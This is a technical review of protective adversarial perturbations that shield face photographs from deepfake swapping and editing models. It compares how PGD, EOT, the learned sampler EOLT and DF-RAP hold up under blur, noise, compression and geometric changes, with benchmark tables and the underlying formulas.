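Suppose a perturbation raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 0.05 in a chessboard pattern. A 3×3 box blur averages five pixels of one sign with four of the other, which leaves 0.05/9, or less than 0.006. The face varies slowly from pixel to pixel and loses much less. Real perturbations are less regular than a chessboard, but *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) notes that standard methods also concentrate their changes in high frequencies (fine detail), which JPEG tends to round most coarsely. The paper's own perturbation, trained to survive JPEG, has most of its energy in low and middle frequencies.

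On SimSwap, plain PGD lowers identity similarity from 0.534 to 0.192 if nobody alters the protected photograph. Blurring removes nearly all of this effect. In Yao and colleagues' tests, protected photographs average 0.521 after a blur, compared with 0.529 for unprotected photographs. Under the other five families of transformation, similarity with plain PGD averages between 0.30 and 0.37, so only part of the effect is lost.

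Zhao and colleagues found the same fragility on Stable Diffusion. They measured the generated faces by FID, a distance from real images, so a higher score means worse pictures and better protection. Training on unprotected photographs gave an FID of 119.8, and one type of perturbation raised it to 424.7. JPEG compression lowered it to 129.8, and Gaussian blur to 119.2. With EOT added to the perturbation, the scores after compression and blur were still only 137.1 and 126.1. The task is different, since the generator learns from a whole set of photographs, but the result is a reason not to assume that EOT will solve the problem.

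Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) had already found, in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, that their perturbations against face-editing software failed on blurred images when they knew the software but not the type or strength of the blur. They therefore cycled through a list of blurs while computing the perturbation, using the next blur at each step. This is faster than averaging over many transformations at every step, and the resulting perturbations withstood a variety of blurs. A protector also needs to know whether training on blur helps against other transformations.

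### The cross-transformation matrix

For each of their 30 transformations, Yao and colleagues computed perturbations with PGD and EOT, sampling only that transformation. They ran PGD for 100 steps and limited the perturbation size to 0.05. They then put each set of protected photographs through all 30 transformations, plus a control with no transformation, and swapped the faces with SimSwap. The test used 1,000 pairs of faces from FFHQ, a standard collection of portraits.

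The result is a matrix of roughly a thousand scores. Each score is an average identity similarity:

$$M_{s,t} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\cos\left(\phi\left(F(t(x_i+\delta_i^{s}))\right),\ \phi(x_i)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the training transformation, $\delta_i^{s}$ is the perturbation trained with $s$ for photograph $x_i$, and $t$ is the transformation applied afterwards. $F$ is the face swapper, and $\phi$ is the face-recognition network that turns a face into features. Lower scores mean better protection.

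Each row of the matrix corresponds to one $s$ and each column to one $t$. On the diagonal, $s = t$, so the protector guessed the transformation correctly.

| Training transformation | Test | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, uniform or speckle noise | The same three noises | 0.25–0.32 |
| Noise | Blur | 0.52–0.53 |
| Box blur | Blur, noise and colour-space | 0.24–0.38 |
| Horizontal flip | Anything else | 0.44–0.53 |
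| Hue shift | Average over all tests | 0.47 |
| No protection | Baseline | 0.52 |

### Rows: what each kind of training is good for

Training on noise works well against noise. It scores 0.25 to 0.32 on the noise family, where lower is better, compared with an average of about 0.36 for plain PGD.

Box blur is more versatile, with scores of 0.24 to 0.38 across three families. The colour-space scores are less impressive because plain PGD already averages 0.31 there. The large gain is on blur, where scores fall from above 0.5 to between 0.24 and 0.28. Of the training transformations whose scores the paper gives, box blur would be the best choice for a protector who could use only one.

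Training on horizontal flips helps almost only when somebody flips the photograph. The reason is simple algebra. If $t$ is the flip, then

$$t(x+\delta) = t(x) + t(\delta)$$

and every training step uses the flipped photograph. The procedure therefore amounts to running plain PGD on the mirror image and flipping the finished perturbation back. It should protect the mirror image about as well as plain PGD protects the original. On an unflipped photograph the perturbation is the wrong way round, and the scores suggest that it mostly stops working.

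Training on hue shifts alone seems to be considerably worse than training on no transformation at all. It scores 0.47, slightly better than the 0.52 without protection, but plain PGD, which trains on no transformation, averages 0.36 in a later comparison in the same paper. Plain PGD ran for 150 steps there instead of 100, but that can hardly explain a gap of 0.11. Even the small benefit over no protection may be overstated, because some transformations hinder the swap by themselves, and unprotected photographs in the later comparison average 0.48 to 0.50 once transformed.

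Seven of the 30 rows (median blur, hue, solarising, sharpening, swirling and the two flips) are similarly poor, with scores above 0.45 for most transformations they were not trained on. EOT with uniform sampling gives these transformations as much weight as box blur, so Yao and colleagues then trained a network to set the weights.

### Columns: which changes are hard to defend against

Blur is the hardest family of transformations to protect against without training on it. Perturbations trained on other families mostly score 0.52 to 0.55 on blur. Yao and colleagues describe the scores of noise-trained perturbations as rising by 80 to 90% from noise tests to blur tests, but a comparison with unprotected photographs is more informative. Unprotected photographs average 0.53 to 0.55 after a blur, so a noise-trained perturbation that scores 0.52 or 0.53 offers almost no protection.

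Crops and horizontal flips also stay hard to protect against unless the protector trains on them. Their columns average 0.47 and 0.46. Most geometric transformations stay above 0.45 when the training transformation comes from another family, except vertical flips, which defeat the face swapper on their own.

Outside the seven poor rows, perturbations trained on other transformations protect against noise, colour-space changes and stylisation better than against blur or geometric changes. Single columns can be misleading, though. Solarising, for example, disturbs the swap by itself, so its column makes the perturbations look better than they are. The fair comparison is with an unprotected photograph that has gone through the same change.

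### Differences inside a family

Scores vary across the three types of compression. Most are above 0.5 for JPEG, but they are clearly lower for deleting Fourier components and reducing colour precision. Averaging the three would make protection against compression look moderately good, although JPEG is the type most likely to be applied to ordinary photographs.

Training a perturbation on median blur is nearly useless, whereas training on box, Gaussian or motion blur carries over well to the other two and to most other transformation families. As a test, median blur behaves like the other blurs, and perturbations trained outside the blur family fail on it. Someone protecting a face who chose median blur to represent all blurs would therefore conclude that training on blur doesn't work.

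Yao and colleagues don't explain this, but one plausible reason is how the gradient passes through each filter. A box blur averages all nine pixels in a neighbourhood, so the gradient reaches all nine. A median filter passes the gradient only to the pixel with the middle value, even though a larger change to one of the other eight could alter the result. PGD may then find a perturbation that fits one particular ordering of the pixels and fails when another transformation disturbs that ordering.

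Results for stylisation and geometric changes are also uneven. The seven poor rows include hue, solarising and sharpening, but not brightness, contrast, saturation or gamma. They also include both flips and swirling, but not cropping or affine changes. Knowing that a defence was trained on "stylisation" or "geometric changes" is therefore not enough to predict what it will withstand.

### Blur training covers noise, but noise training does not cover blur

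The most useful pattern in the matrix is that a perturbation trained on box blur still works after someone adds noise, but one trained on noise fails after a blur. If transfer depended only on how similar two families of transformations are, it should be about equally good in both directions.

Independent evidence covers part of this. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, tested seven defences on eight generators, including SimSwap. They scored identity by a ratio:

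$$R = 1 - \frac{1-\cos\left(\phi(x),\ \phi(F(x))\right)}{1-\cos\left(\phi(x),\ \phi(F(x+\delta))\right)}$$

The numerator is the identity lost in the swap without protection, and the denominator is the identity lost with protection. A score of 0 means that the perturbation has no effect. Higher scores mean better protection, whereas for identity similarity lower values do. Yao and colleagues' averages for plain PGD convert to about 0.42 without a transformation and 0.03 after a blur. Baek and colleagues measured similar values, 0.441 and 0.028, despite using different photographs and settings.

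Their SimSwap results include the blur-trained method of Ruiz and colleagues and DF-RAP, a defence trained on imitated JPEG compression:

| Change after protection | Plain PGD | Trained on blur | Trained on JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.382 | 0.371 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 0.028 | 0.410 | 0.211 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.039 | 0.380 | 0.306 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.229 | 0.388 | 0.393 |
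| Gaussian noise | 0.441 | 0.382 | 0.371 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 0.3% of pixels | 0.410 | 0.374 | 0.354 |

The blur-trained perturbation remains effective in every test but scores lower on untouched photographs. This is consistent with the box-blur row, but the noise tests are weak evidence. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, less than one of the 256 levels in an image file, and plain PGD withstands it equally well. The benchmark also has no noise-trained perturbation, so only the matrix supports the other half of the asymmetry, that noise training fails on blur.

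The benchmark shows a second imbalance, between blur and JPEG. Training on blur preserves nearly all the protection at JPEG quality 70, while training on JPEG preserves only 57% of it under strong blur (0.211 of 0.371). Protection also depends on the strength of the transformation. Plain PGD keeps about half of its effect at JPEG quality 90 but about a tenth at quality 70, and averaging over all JPEG strengths would hide this difference.

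### One generator, full access and one score

The matrix comes only from SimSwap, the face swapper the perturbations were made for. Perturbations transfer badly between generators. In the benchmark of Baek and colleagues, a plain PGD perturbation made for SimSwap scores about 0.005 on BlendFace, another face swapper, while one made for BlendFace scores 0.385. A forger who changes software may therefore defeat the protection without transforming the photograph.

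Even with full access to the weights, plain PGD scores only about 0.04 on DiffSwap and DiffFace, which build the swapped face by removing noise step by step. Blurring has little protection to remove on such generators, and the row and column patterns might look quite different.

*ID-Eraser* (2026) argues that modern face swappers ignore most small pixel changes when they extract identity. The SimSwap results contradict this for a protector with full access, but the claim would help explain the poor transfer.

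Identity similarity also measures only one way a swap can fail. A perturbation can leave the identity recognisable and still ruin the picture, or produce a clean picture of the wrong person. On SimSwap, Latent Attack, which targets the generator's internal features, beats plain PGD on the identity ratio by 0.614 to 0.441, but plain PGD changes the output's pixels more than three times as much, measured by mean squared error. A matrix of pixel errors could therefore rank the training transformations differently.

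The matrix tests only fairly simple changes, one at a time. A real photograph may be cropped, resized and compressed in succession. A determined forger can also use a purifier such as GrIDPure, which Zhao and colleagues built to remove protective perturbations. It divides the photograph into overlapping tiles, adds a little noise to each, removes the noise with a diffusion model and blends the result with the original. It repeats this several times, taking about two minutes in total for a 512×512 image on one graphics card.

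## Learning which transformations to train on

EOLT, which Yao and colleagues published in December 2025, replaces uniform sampling with probabilities from a small network. The network takes the photograph as input, so the sampling can differ between photographs.

Much of the training procedure comes from work on classifiers. In *AROID*, Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), two of whom later worked on EOLT, trained a network to pick augmentations (random edits to the training images, such as crops and rotations) for each image during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their classifier was 55.9% accurate under attack, compared with 52.3% when trained with ordinary flips and crops. Learning the choice of augmentations alongside a smaller classifier took about 9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 412 hours for an earlier method that retrained the classifier for every candidate setting.

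### One round of training

EOLT's policy network is a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Each output stands for one transformation at one strength, so a weak Gaussian blur and a strong one are separate options. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues also fitted strengths to data, but their search produced one setting for all images.

For each training photograph, the procedure is:

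1. Draw ten sequences of six transformation-and-strength pairs from the network's probabilities.
2. For each sequence, compute a protective perturbation in a single step with the fast gradient sign method, using the usual limit of 0.05.
3. Put each of the ten protected photographs through every transformation in a validation set, swap the faces, and measure how far the results are from the unprotected swap. The average difference is the sequence's reward.
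4. Adjust the network so that sequences with above-average rewards become more likely.

The reward for sequence $j$, with perturbation $\delta_j$, is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{t \in S_v}\left\|F(t(x+\delta_j)) - F(x)\right\|_2^2$$

where $S_v$ is the validation set and $F$ the face swapper. In the main experiment $S_v$ contains all 30 transformations, so one photograph needs 10 × 30 = 300 face swaps per round. With 1,000 training photographs and five passes over them, that makes about 1.5 million swaps, plus the gradient steps. Running PGD for its full 150 steps on every sequence would make the gradient part 150 times as expensive, which is why training uses one-step perturbations.

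Once the network is trained, the protector runs the full 150-step PGD on the photograph, sampling transformations from the network's probabilities instead of uniformly. This assumes that transformations which help a one-step perturbation also help a 150-step one. Yao and colleagues don't test this assumption separately, but judging by the final scores, it seems to hold well enough.

The reward measures pixel differences, while the results tables report identity similarity, and the two don't always change together. The reward also compares each swap with $F(x)$, the swap from the untouched photograph, so it includes any damage the transformation does by itself. A vertical flip, for example, gives a large reward even with no perturbation. But all ten sequences are evaluated on the same validation transformations, so much of that extra reward cancels in the next step.

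### REINFORCE and the mean baseline

Ordinary training would follow the gradient of the reward back to the network's weights. That doesn't work here, because a random draw from a list of options has no gradient. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of methods called REINFORCE that avoid the problem. If $p_\theta(s)$ is the probability of drawing sequence $s$ and $r(s)$ its reward, then

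$$\nabla_\theta \sum_s p_\theta(s)\,r(s) = \sum_s p_\theta(s)\,r(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s)$$

because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The right-hand side is an average over draws, so a handful of sampled sequences gives an estimate of it. The reward enters only as a number. Nobody has to differentiate the transformations with respect to their strengths, or the face swapper with respect to the network's choices.

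EOLT first subtracts the mean reward $m$ of the $T$ sequences. With the sign reversed, because training lowers a loss, this gives

$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = \frac{(m - r_1)\log p_1 + \dots + (m - r_T)\log p_T}{T}, \qquad m = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_T}{T}$$

Here $T$ is 10, and $p_j$ is the product of the probabilities of the six pairs in sequence $j$. The rewards are squared differences, so they are never negative. Without subtracting their mean, the update would make every sampled sequence more likely, including the bad ones, and the good ones would become more likely relative to the bad ones only slowly. On average, subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of the update, but it makes the update a tenth smaller because each reward is included in the mean subtracted from it.

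A small example shows how the credit falls. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose there are only three options (blur, noise and hue), the network gives each a probability of 1/3, and it draws three sequences of two:

| Sequence | Invented reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise | 0.09 | +0.03 |
| Blur, hue | 0.06 | 0 |
| Noise, hue | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Every sequence has probability 1/9, so the loss is $-\frac{1}{3}(0.03 - 0.03)\log\frac{1}{9} = 0$. This value means little, because REINFORCE uses only the gradient of the loss. For a softmax, the gradient of $\log p_j$ with respect to an option's raw output is the number of times the option occurs in the sequence minus the expected number, which is 2/3 here. Multiplying these gradients by the adjusted rewards and averaging gives changes of +0.01 for blur, 0 for noise and −0.01 for hue. Noise was in both the best and the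 worst sequence, so the two effects cancel. If the raw outputs move by 20 times these amounts, the probabilities become 40% for blur, 33% for noise and 27% for hue.

With six pairs per sequence and ten sequences, a single round is much noisier than this. A useless pair gets credit whenever it appears with good ones, and this error averages out only over many rounds. Yao and colleagues report that using longer sequences, more sequences or larger batches often makes training more stable but takes considerably more computation.

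### The probability cap

REINFORCE can also lock in on pairs that did well early, because their higher probability means they are sampled more often, leaving fewer draws to test the others. EOLT therefore caps the probability of any pair at 1/6 during sampling. The cap is loose, since thirty transformations at nine strengths each would make 270 pairs, and 1/6 is roughly 40 times the uniform share of about 0.4%.

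The paper tests caps of 1/10, 1/8, 1/6 and 1/5. According to the paper, a low cap flattens the differences between pairs, a high cap lets the distribution collapse, and both reduce robustness. In all four runs, the validation loss stayed above that of uniform EOT.

A cap on pairs guarantees at least six pairs, but all six could be the same transformation, such as Gaussian blur at six strengths. Li and colleagues penalise an augmentation's probability when it rises above four times the average share or falls below a lower limit, set at 0.8 or 0.9 of that share depending on the classifier. This keeps nearly every augmentation in use. EOLT has no lower limit and can drop a transformation altogether, which is reasonable if training on hue shifts does more harm than good. But it can also drop a whole family of transformations, and the cap does not restore them.

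### Results by family

The next table gives the average identity similarity on the 1,000 training pairs, where lower is better. DF-RAP is a rival defence that trains against a learned imitation of compression. The last column gives the reduction relative to the best of the three rivals in that row.

| Change after protection | No defence | Plain PGD | DF-RAP | Uniform EOT | EOLT | Gain over best rival |
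|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.540 | 0.191 | 0.273 | 0.308 | 0.180 | 6% |
| Noise | 0.503 | 0.359 | 0.386 | 0.365 | 0.260 | 28% |
| Colour-space | 0.513 | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.348 | 0.243 | 22% |
| Blur | 0.551 | 0.526 | 0.490 | 0.304 | 0.242 | 20% |
| Stylisation | 0.485 | 0.306 | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.214 | 30% |
| Compression | 0.498 | 0.373 | 0.354 | 0.327 | 0.241 | 26% |
| Geometric | 0.441 | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.299 | 0.261 | 13% |
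| All 30 transformations | 0.496 | 0.364 | 0.373 | 0.328 | 0.242 | 26% |

EOLT scores best in every row. Its gain is largest for stylisation (about 30%) and smallest for geometric changes (about 13%).

The last column compares EOLT with the best rival for each family, which is plain PGD for noise, colour-space changes and stylisation, and uniform EOT for blur, compression and geometric changes. The overall 26% is relative to uniform EOT only. On colour-space changes, EOLT gains 22% over plain PGD but 30% over uniform EOT, so the ranking of families by gain depends partly on the choice of rival.

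Uniform EOT does rather badly in this comparison. It helps most on blur, where it lowers the score from 0.526 to 0.304, and it also helps on compression and geometric changes. But it does slightly worse than plain PGD on noise, colour and stylisation, and much worse on an unaltered photograph (0.308 against 0.191), where it loses over a third of the protection.

EOLT doesn't have that drawback. It scores 0.180 on untouched photographs, better than plain PGD, which is odd because plain PGD optimises for exactly that case. This may be partly because PGD maximises a pixel difference while the scores in the table measure identity, so a method can do worse at PGD's objective and still score better here. Sampling blurs may also push the perturbation towards broader patterns that affect the identity features more, though both explanations are guesses.

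Both methods ran for 150 PGD steps, which is a fair comparison because uniform EOT stops improving after about 50 steps and EOLT after about 150. Small design choices don't seem to matter much. Replacing the standard policy network with a vision transformer or a wider residual network gave overall scores of 0.241 and 0.243, against 0.238 for the standard one. With a learning rate a hundred times too high, the score was 0.263, still far better than uniform EOT's.

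The comparison lacks a simpler form of non-uniform sampling. Seven of the 30 transformations did poorly in the single-transformation tests, and a protector could remove them by hand and sample the other 23 uniformly. That might achieve a good part of EOLT's gain without a policy network. Another useful baseline would be one fixed set of learned weights for all photographs. The paper's ablations vary the architecture, the learning rate, the cap and the number of steps, but they don't separate the benefit of learning weights from the benefit of choosing them anew for each photograph.

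### Photographs the network had not seen

The table above uses photographs the network was trained on. On another 1,000 pairs, the scores are almost the same. The overall score is 0.238 instead of 0.242, and no family differs by more than 0.008. The slight improvement probably has nothing to do with the defence, since unprotected photographs also score lower on the new pairs (0.482 instead of 0.496). The gains over the best rival are nearly identical too, at 30% for stylisation, 13% for geometric changes and 26% overall.

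This is good evidence that the policy did not memorise its training photographs, but weaker evidence that the network adapts to each face, because a network that gave every photograph roughly the same probabilities would also pass this test. In both cases PGD still computes a new perturbation for each photograph, with full access to SimSwap, so only the sampling probabilities have to carry over.

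### What the policy learned

Yao and colleagues plot the learned probabilities for a smaller run with nine training transformations at nine strengths (81 pairs). Averaged over the training photographs, the network assigned much of the probability to Gaussian blur and uniform noise, and almost none to hue shifts and solarising. This fits the single-transformation matrix, where perturbations trained on Gaussian blur transferred to most other families, noise training worked well against noise, and hue and solarising were among the seven poor choices.

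The agreement is reassuring because the network never had access to the matrix and reached a similar ranking using only rewards from one-step perturbations. But a low probability doesn't prove that a transformation is harmful. If two transformations have the same effect, REINFORCE may favour the one that happened to earn higher rewards early in training, and the cap is loose enough to allow this.

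The choice of transformations also depends on the validation set. In experiments that varied which members of each family went into training and validation, the network raised the probability of blurs whenever both sets contained some, except when the only training blur was median blur, which is useless for training. The policy therefore favours blur partly because the reward includes performance on blurred validation images, which only a suitable training blur can improve.

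### Unseen transformations within a family

In the main table, the protector trains on every transformation used in the test, and the reward covers the same 30. This is the most favourable case, because the protector has anticipated every transformation the forger uses. Two further tests leave some transformations out of training.

The within-family test splits each family into three parts. The network can sample only from the training column, and its reward comes from the validation column.

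| Family | Training | Validation | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Speckle, pepper | Poisson | Gaussian, uniform, salt |
| Colour-space | YUV noise, grey mixing | LAB noise | HSV noise, XYZ noise |
| Blur | Box, motion | Median | Gaussian |
| Stylisation | Brightness, saturation, sharpness | Hue | Contrast, gamma, solarising |
| Compression | JPEG | Fourier deletion | Colour precision |
| Geometric | Horizontal flip, vertical flip | Affine | Crop, swirl |

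On the 12 held-out transformations, EOLT scores 0.281 (lower is better), against 0.380 for uniform EOT, the best rival, and 0.393 for plain PGD. This is a large gain of 26% over uniform EOT. The paper reports a 29.0% gain for this test, but that figure is an average over all 30 transformations, including those used in training and validation. On the untouched photograph, EOLT does no worse than plain PGD (0.187 against 0.191).

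The held-out transformations are often similar to the training ones. A box blur and a Gaussian blur of similar width change a picture in almost the same way, and HSV noise is similar to YUV noise. Crop and swirl are less like flips, but the paper gives only the average over the 12, so we can't tell whether those two did worse.

### Unseen families

In the across-family test, each family of transformations was used in only one stage. Training used blur and stylisation (11 transformations), validation used noise and geometric changes (11), and the final test used colour-space changes and compression (8).

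| Method | No transformation | Training families | Validation families | Held-out families | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.475 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Plain PGD | 0.191 | 0.386 | 0.363 | 0.335 | 0.364 |
| DF-RAP | 0.273 | 0.383 | 0.379 | 0.349 | 0.373 |
| Uniform EOT | 0.342 | 0.328 | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.348 |
| EOLT | 0.226 | 0.233 | 0.299 | 0.280 | 0.270 |

EOLT again performs best on every group of transformations, but by a smaller margin. Its reported gain is 22.4% across all 30 transformations. On the held-out families, the next-best method is plain PGD rather than uniform EOT, and EOLT's gain over it is 16%.

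The main table allows a rough estimate of how much worse EOLT does when families are left out of training. Its average over the same eight colour-space and compression transformations worsens from 0.242 with all families in training to 0.280 without the missing ones. The validation families worsen by about the same amount, from 0.260 to 0.299, even though they determine the reward. The network can only choose among blurs and stylisations, and apparently no mixture of those replaces training directly on noise and geometric changes.

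In this setting, EOLT also protects untouched photographs less well than plain PGD, scoring 0.226 against 0.191 (lower is better). With all 30 transformations available, EOLT scores 0.180.

The choice of held-out families makes the test easier. Training included blur, the family whose members carry over best to others, and plain PGD already keeps a fair amount of its effect on the held-out families. Holding out blur would be a harder test, since perturbations trained on other families mostly offer no protection after a blur. The result would be much stronger if EOLT still worked in that test.

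### An average reward and the weakest family

A forger can try a few transformations and keep the best swap, so in practice the protection is only as good as its weakest case. EOLT's reward doesn't reflect this because it is a plain average over the validation transformations.

EOLT can favour a sequence that leaves one family of transformations nearly unprotected. In an invented example with three families, one sequence disrupts the swap by 0.06 in each, while another disrupts it by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.01. EOLT would make the second more likely because its average is higher, at about 0.077. Families with more members also count for more. In the main experiment, stylisation supplies seven of the 30 transformations in the reward and compression only three.

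In the published results, this did little visible damage. On the training photographs, EOLT's worst family average is 0.261, for geometric changes, while uniform EOT's is 0.365, for noise. The worst average therefore improved too, but the reward did not require this, and it might not happen with other transformations or another face swapper. Family averages can also hide a poor result on one transformation, and the table does not list EOLT's scores for single transformations.

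Learning weights for the worst case is an older idea than EOLT. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, computed perturbations against classifiers by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_i}\left[f(t(x+\delta))\right] - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\right\|_2^2$$

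Here $f$ is a loss that gets smaller as the attack succeeds, $p_i$ is the $i$-th kind of transformation, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The inner maximisation moves weight to whichever transformation the attack handles worst. The last term pulls the weights towards equality, so a very large $\gamma$ gives uniform EOT. The method has no policy network and alternates single update steps on the weights and the perturbation.

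Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with flips, brightness, gamma and cropping. For one of their four classifiers, accuracy on horizontally flipped adversarial images fell from 21.9% to 14.8%, which means the attack became more effective on them. It became slightly less effective on unflipped images, where accuracy rose from 7.7% to 8.5%. The share of images on which the attack worked in all six versions rose from 56.5% to 63.6%.

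The closest recent counterpart in photo protection is SRIM, a method for resizing that Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*. Image editors usually shrink a large photograph before working on it, by a factor its owner doesn't know. They note that EOT and EOLT both maximise an average, whereas SRIM concentrates on the scale where protection is currently weakest. It keeps a running score $r_k$ for each of several scales and samples scale $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{-r_k/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the sampling more.

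The score measures how different the edit of a protected photograph looks from the edit of the original, so higher is better. On one editor, FLUX.2-klein 4B, the score at the worst scale rose from 0.382 with EOT to 0.463 with SRIM, while the average rose only from 0.474 to 0.489. EOT was a little better at the moderate scales, and almost all of SRIM's advantage was at the largest reduction, where the photograph shrinks to an eighth of its width.

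However, most of that gain is possible without tracking the weakest scale. In a smaller test with 40 photographs, EOT had a worst-case score of 0.360 and SRIM 0.398, but SRIM with nearly equal probabilities for all its scales reached 0.406. It seems to be enough that SRIM's list of scales includes both ends of the range, which EOT's random draws rarely reach. The experiments don't cover noise, blur or colour changes as training transformations, so they only suggest what a worst-case version of EOLT might gain. A simple first attempt would be to give every family the same share of the reward and check whether the weakest one improves before adding anything more complex.

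## A learned model of compression, tested on compressed and resized images

EOLT learns how often to sample each transformation, but the transformations themselves are fixed formulas. DF-RAP, one of the methods compared with EOLT above, uses only compression and learns a model of it from data. Qu, Xi and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *DF-RAP* to protect photographs posted on social networks. These networks usually compress uploads with software that outsiders can't inspect, so someone protecting a photo can't compute a gradient through it.

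### Computing a perturbation through an imitation

As Yao and colleagues describe it, DF-RAP gets around this with a generative adversarial network (GAN) called ComGAN, which mimics the compression of various online platforms. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, which in this case are presumably photographs that a platform has compressed. With the trained generator written as $C$, the protector looks for

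$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\left(F(C(x+\delta)),\, F(x)\right)$$

where $F$ is the software that swaps or edits the face. At every PGD step, the protected photograph goes through $C$ and then $F$, and the gradient comes back through both. $C$ is a neural network, so it has a usable gradient, unlike the rounding in real JPEG. The protector then posts $x+\delta$, and the platform applies its real compression.

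*Image Privacy Protection*, a 2024 survey, says that DF-RAP is especially effective on networks with stricter compression, and describes the imitation's task as learning how compression disrupts perturbations. This is harder than learning what a compressed photograph looks like. DF-RAP's perturbations change each pixel by at most 0.05. If a platform's compression removed the perturbation and changed nothing else, an imitation that simply returned its input would have a mean squared error of at most 0.05² = 0.0025, but computing a perturbation through it would be the same as plain PGD.

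Imitation networks gave the attacker worse gradients than no imitation at all in the evaluation of the Barrage of Random Transforms. DF-RAP needs only one imitation, so errors can't build up over a chain of them. But the Barrage's attackers could run the real transformations forwards and needed the imitations only for gradients, while a protector can hardly upload a photograph to a social network at every PGD step. DF-RAP therefore uses $C$ for the forward pass as well, so an error in $C$ affects both the image that $F$ receives and the gradient.

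A platform may also do more to a photograph than compress it. *Three-in-One* (2024), a defence against searching for a person's face in a database, imitates more of this processing. Its examples of platform processing include JPEG at quality 60, resizing by a factor of 3/2 and a light Gaussian blur. It imitates the processing with an encoder-decoder network followed by a differentiable version of JPEG. This combination first processes the tiles of a grid separately, then the reassembled photograph.

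### What the specialisation gains

In Yao and colleagues' results by transformation family, DF-RAP is only slightly better than plain PGD on compression, with an identity similarity of 0.354 against 0.373. On their second set of 1,000 pairs, the difference is smaller (0.359 against 0.366).

It does worse than plain PGD on every family except blur, where its score of 0.490 still indicates weak protection. The gap is largest on untransformed photographs, where it scores 0.273 and PGD scores 0.191.

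On these figures DF-RAP seems hardly worth using. But the compression family also includes deleting Fourier components and reducing colour precision. Suppose that on those two DF-RAP does worse than plain PGD by 0.082, as it does on untransformed photographs. The family average improves by 0.019, so the score for JPEG would have to improve by

$$3 \times 0.019 + 2 \times 0.082 = 0.221$$

The benchmark of Baek and colleagues supports this rough estimate. On SimSwap at JPEG quality 70, the identity ratios of 0.306 for DF-RAP and 0.039 for plain PGD correspond to a difference of about 0.19 in identity similarity. DF-RAP's advantage is smaller at quality 90, which fits the survey's remark about stricter compression. Specialising in compression therefore probably helps a lot on JPEG, though most of that gain is not visible in the family average.

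Baek and colleagues describe the DF-RAP they tested as using a differentiable approximation of JPEG and don't mention a GAN, so their results may be better evidence about training on JPEG in general than about the learned imitation.

### How much protection remains after one change

For each defence, the benchmark also reports relative robustness, which is the share of its effect that remains after a change $T$ to the protected photograph:

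$$R_{\text{rob}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}\left(x_{\text{ref}},\, G(T(x+\delta))\right)}{\mathcal{L}\left(x_{\text{ref}},\, G(x+\delta)\right)}$$

$G$ is the generator, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly its output went wrong compared with the image $x_{\text{ref}}$. A ratio of 1 means the change did not weaken the protection, and 0 means no protection is left. Baek and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 and average it over eight changes and four measures: pixel error, perceptual distance, the identity ratio and the BRISQUE image-quality score.

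The next table shows the pixel errors for StarGAN, which edits features such as hair colour. Higher values mean better protection. The percentages are the relative robustness without the cap.

| Change after protection | Plain PGD | Trained on blur | DF-RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.372 | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.002 (0%) | 0.060 (20%) | 0.114 (42%) |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.119 (9%) | 0.080 (27%) | 0.334 (124%) |
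| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 1.372 (100%) | 0.300 (100%) | 0.269 (100%) |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 | 0.056 (4%) | 0.317 (105%) | 0.019 (7%) |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.003 | 1.371 (100%) | 0.300 (100%) | 0.270 (100%) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 0.1% of pixels | 1.314 (96%) | 0.271 (90%) | 0.242 (90%) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 0.3% of pixels | 1.204 (88%) | 0.248 (83%) | 0.226 (84%) |

DF-RAP does best under JPEG. Its effect grows by a quarter at quality 90, which makes sense because PGD computed the perturbation on compressed photographs. Its effect also grows on the face swapper BlendFace, where the identity ratio rises from 0.208 to 0.285 at quality 90. A strong blur, however, leaves DF-RAP with almost no effect on StarGAN.

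The blur-trained perturbation withstands the strong blur but loses most of its effect under JPEG. On SimSwap, however, it kept nearly all of its protection at JPEG quality 70 and did better than DF-RAP. The protection that blur training gives against JPEG may therefore be specific to SimSwap. The result on BlendFace is in between, with the perturbation keeping 78% of its identity ratio at quality 70.

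The percentages don't measure how strong a defence was to begin with. Plain PGD starts with about five times the pixel error of the other two, and it still has about five times as much after salt-and-pepper noise on 0.3% of the pixels, although all three lose a similar share.

Three of the eight changes, the weaker blur and both strengths of Gaussian noise, have almost no effect. The blur result is strange because a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel should remove over 99% of a chessboard pattern, but here the pixel errors match those without blur to four decimal places. The filter may have hardly changed the images.

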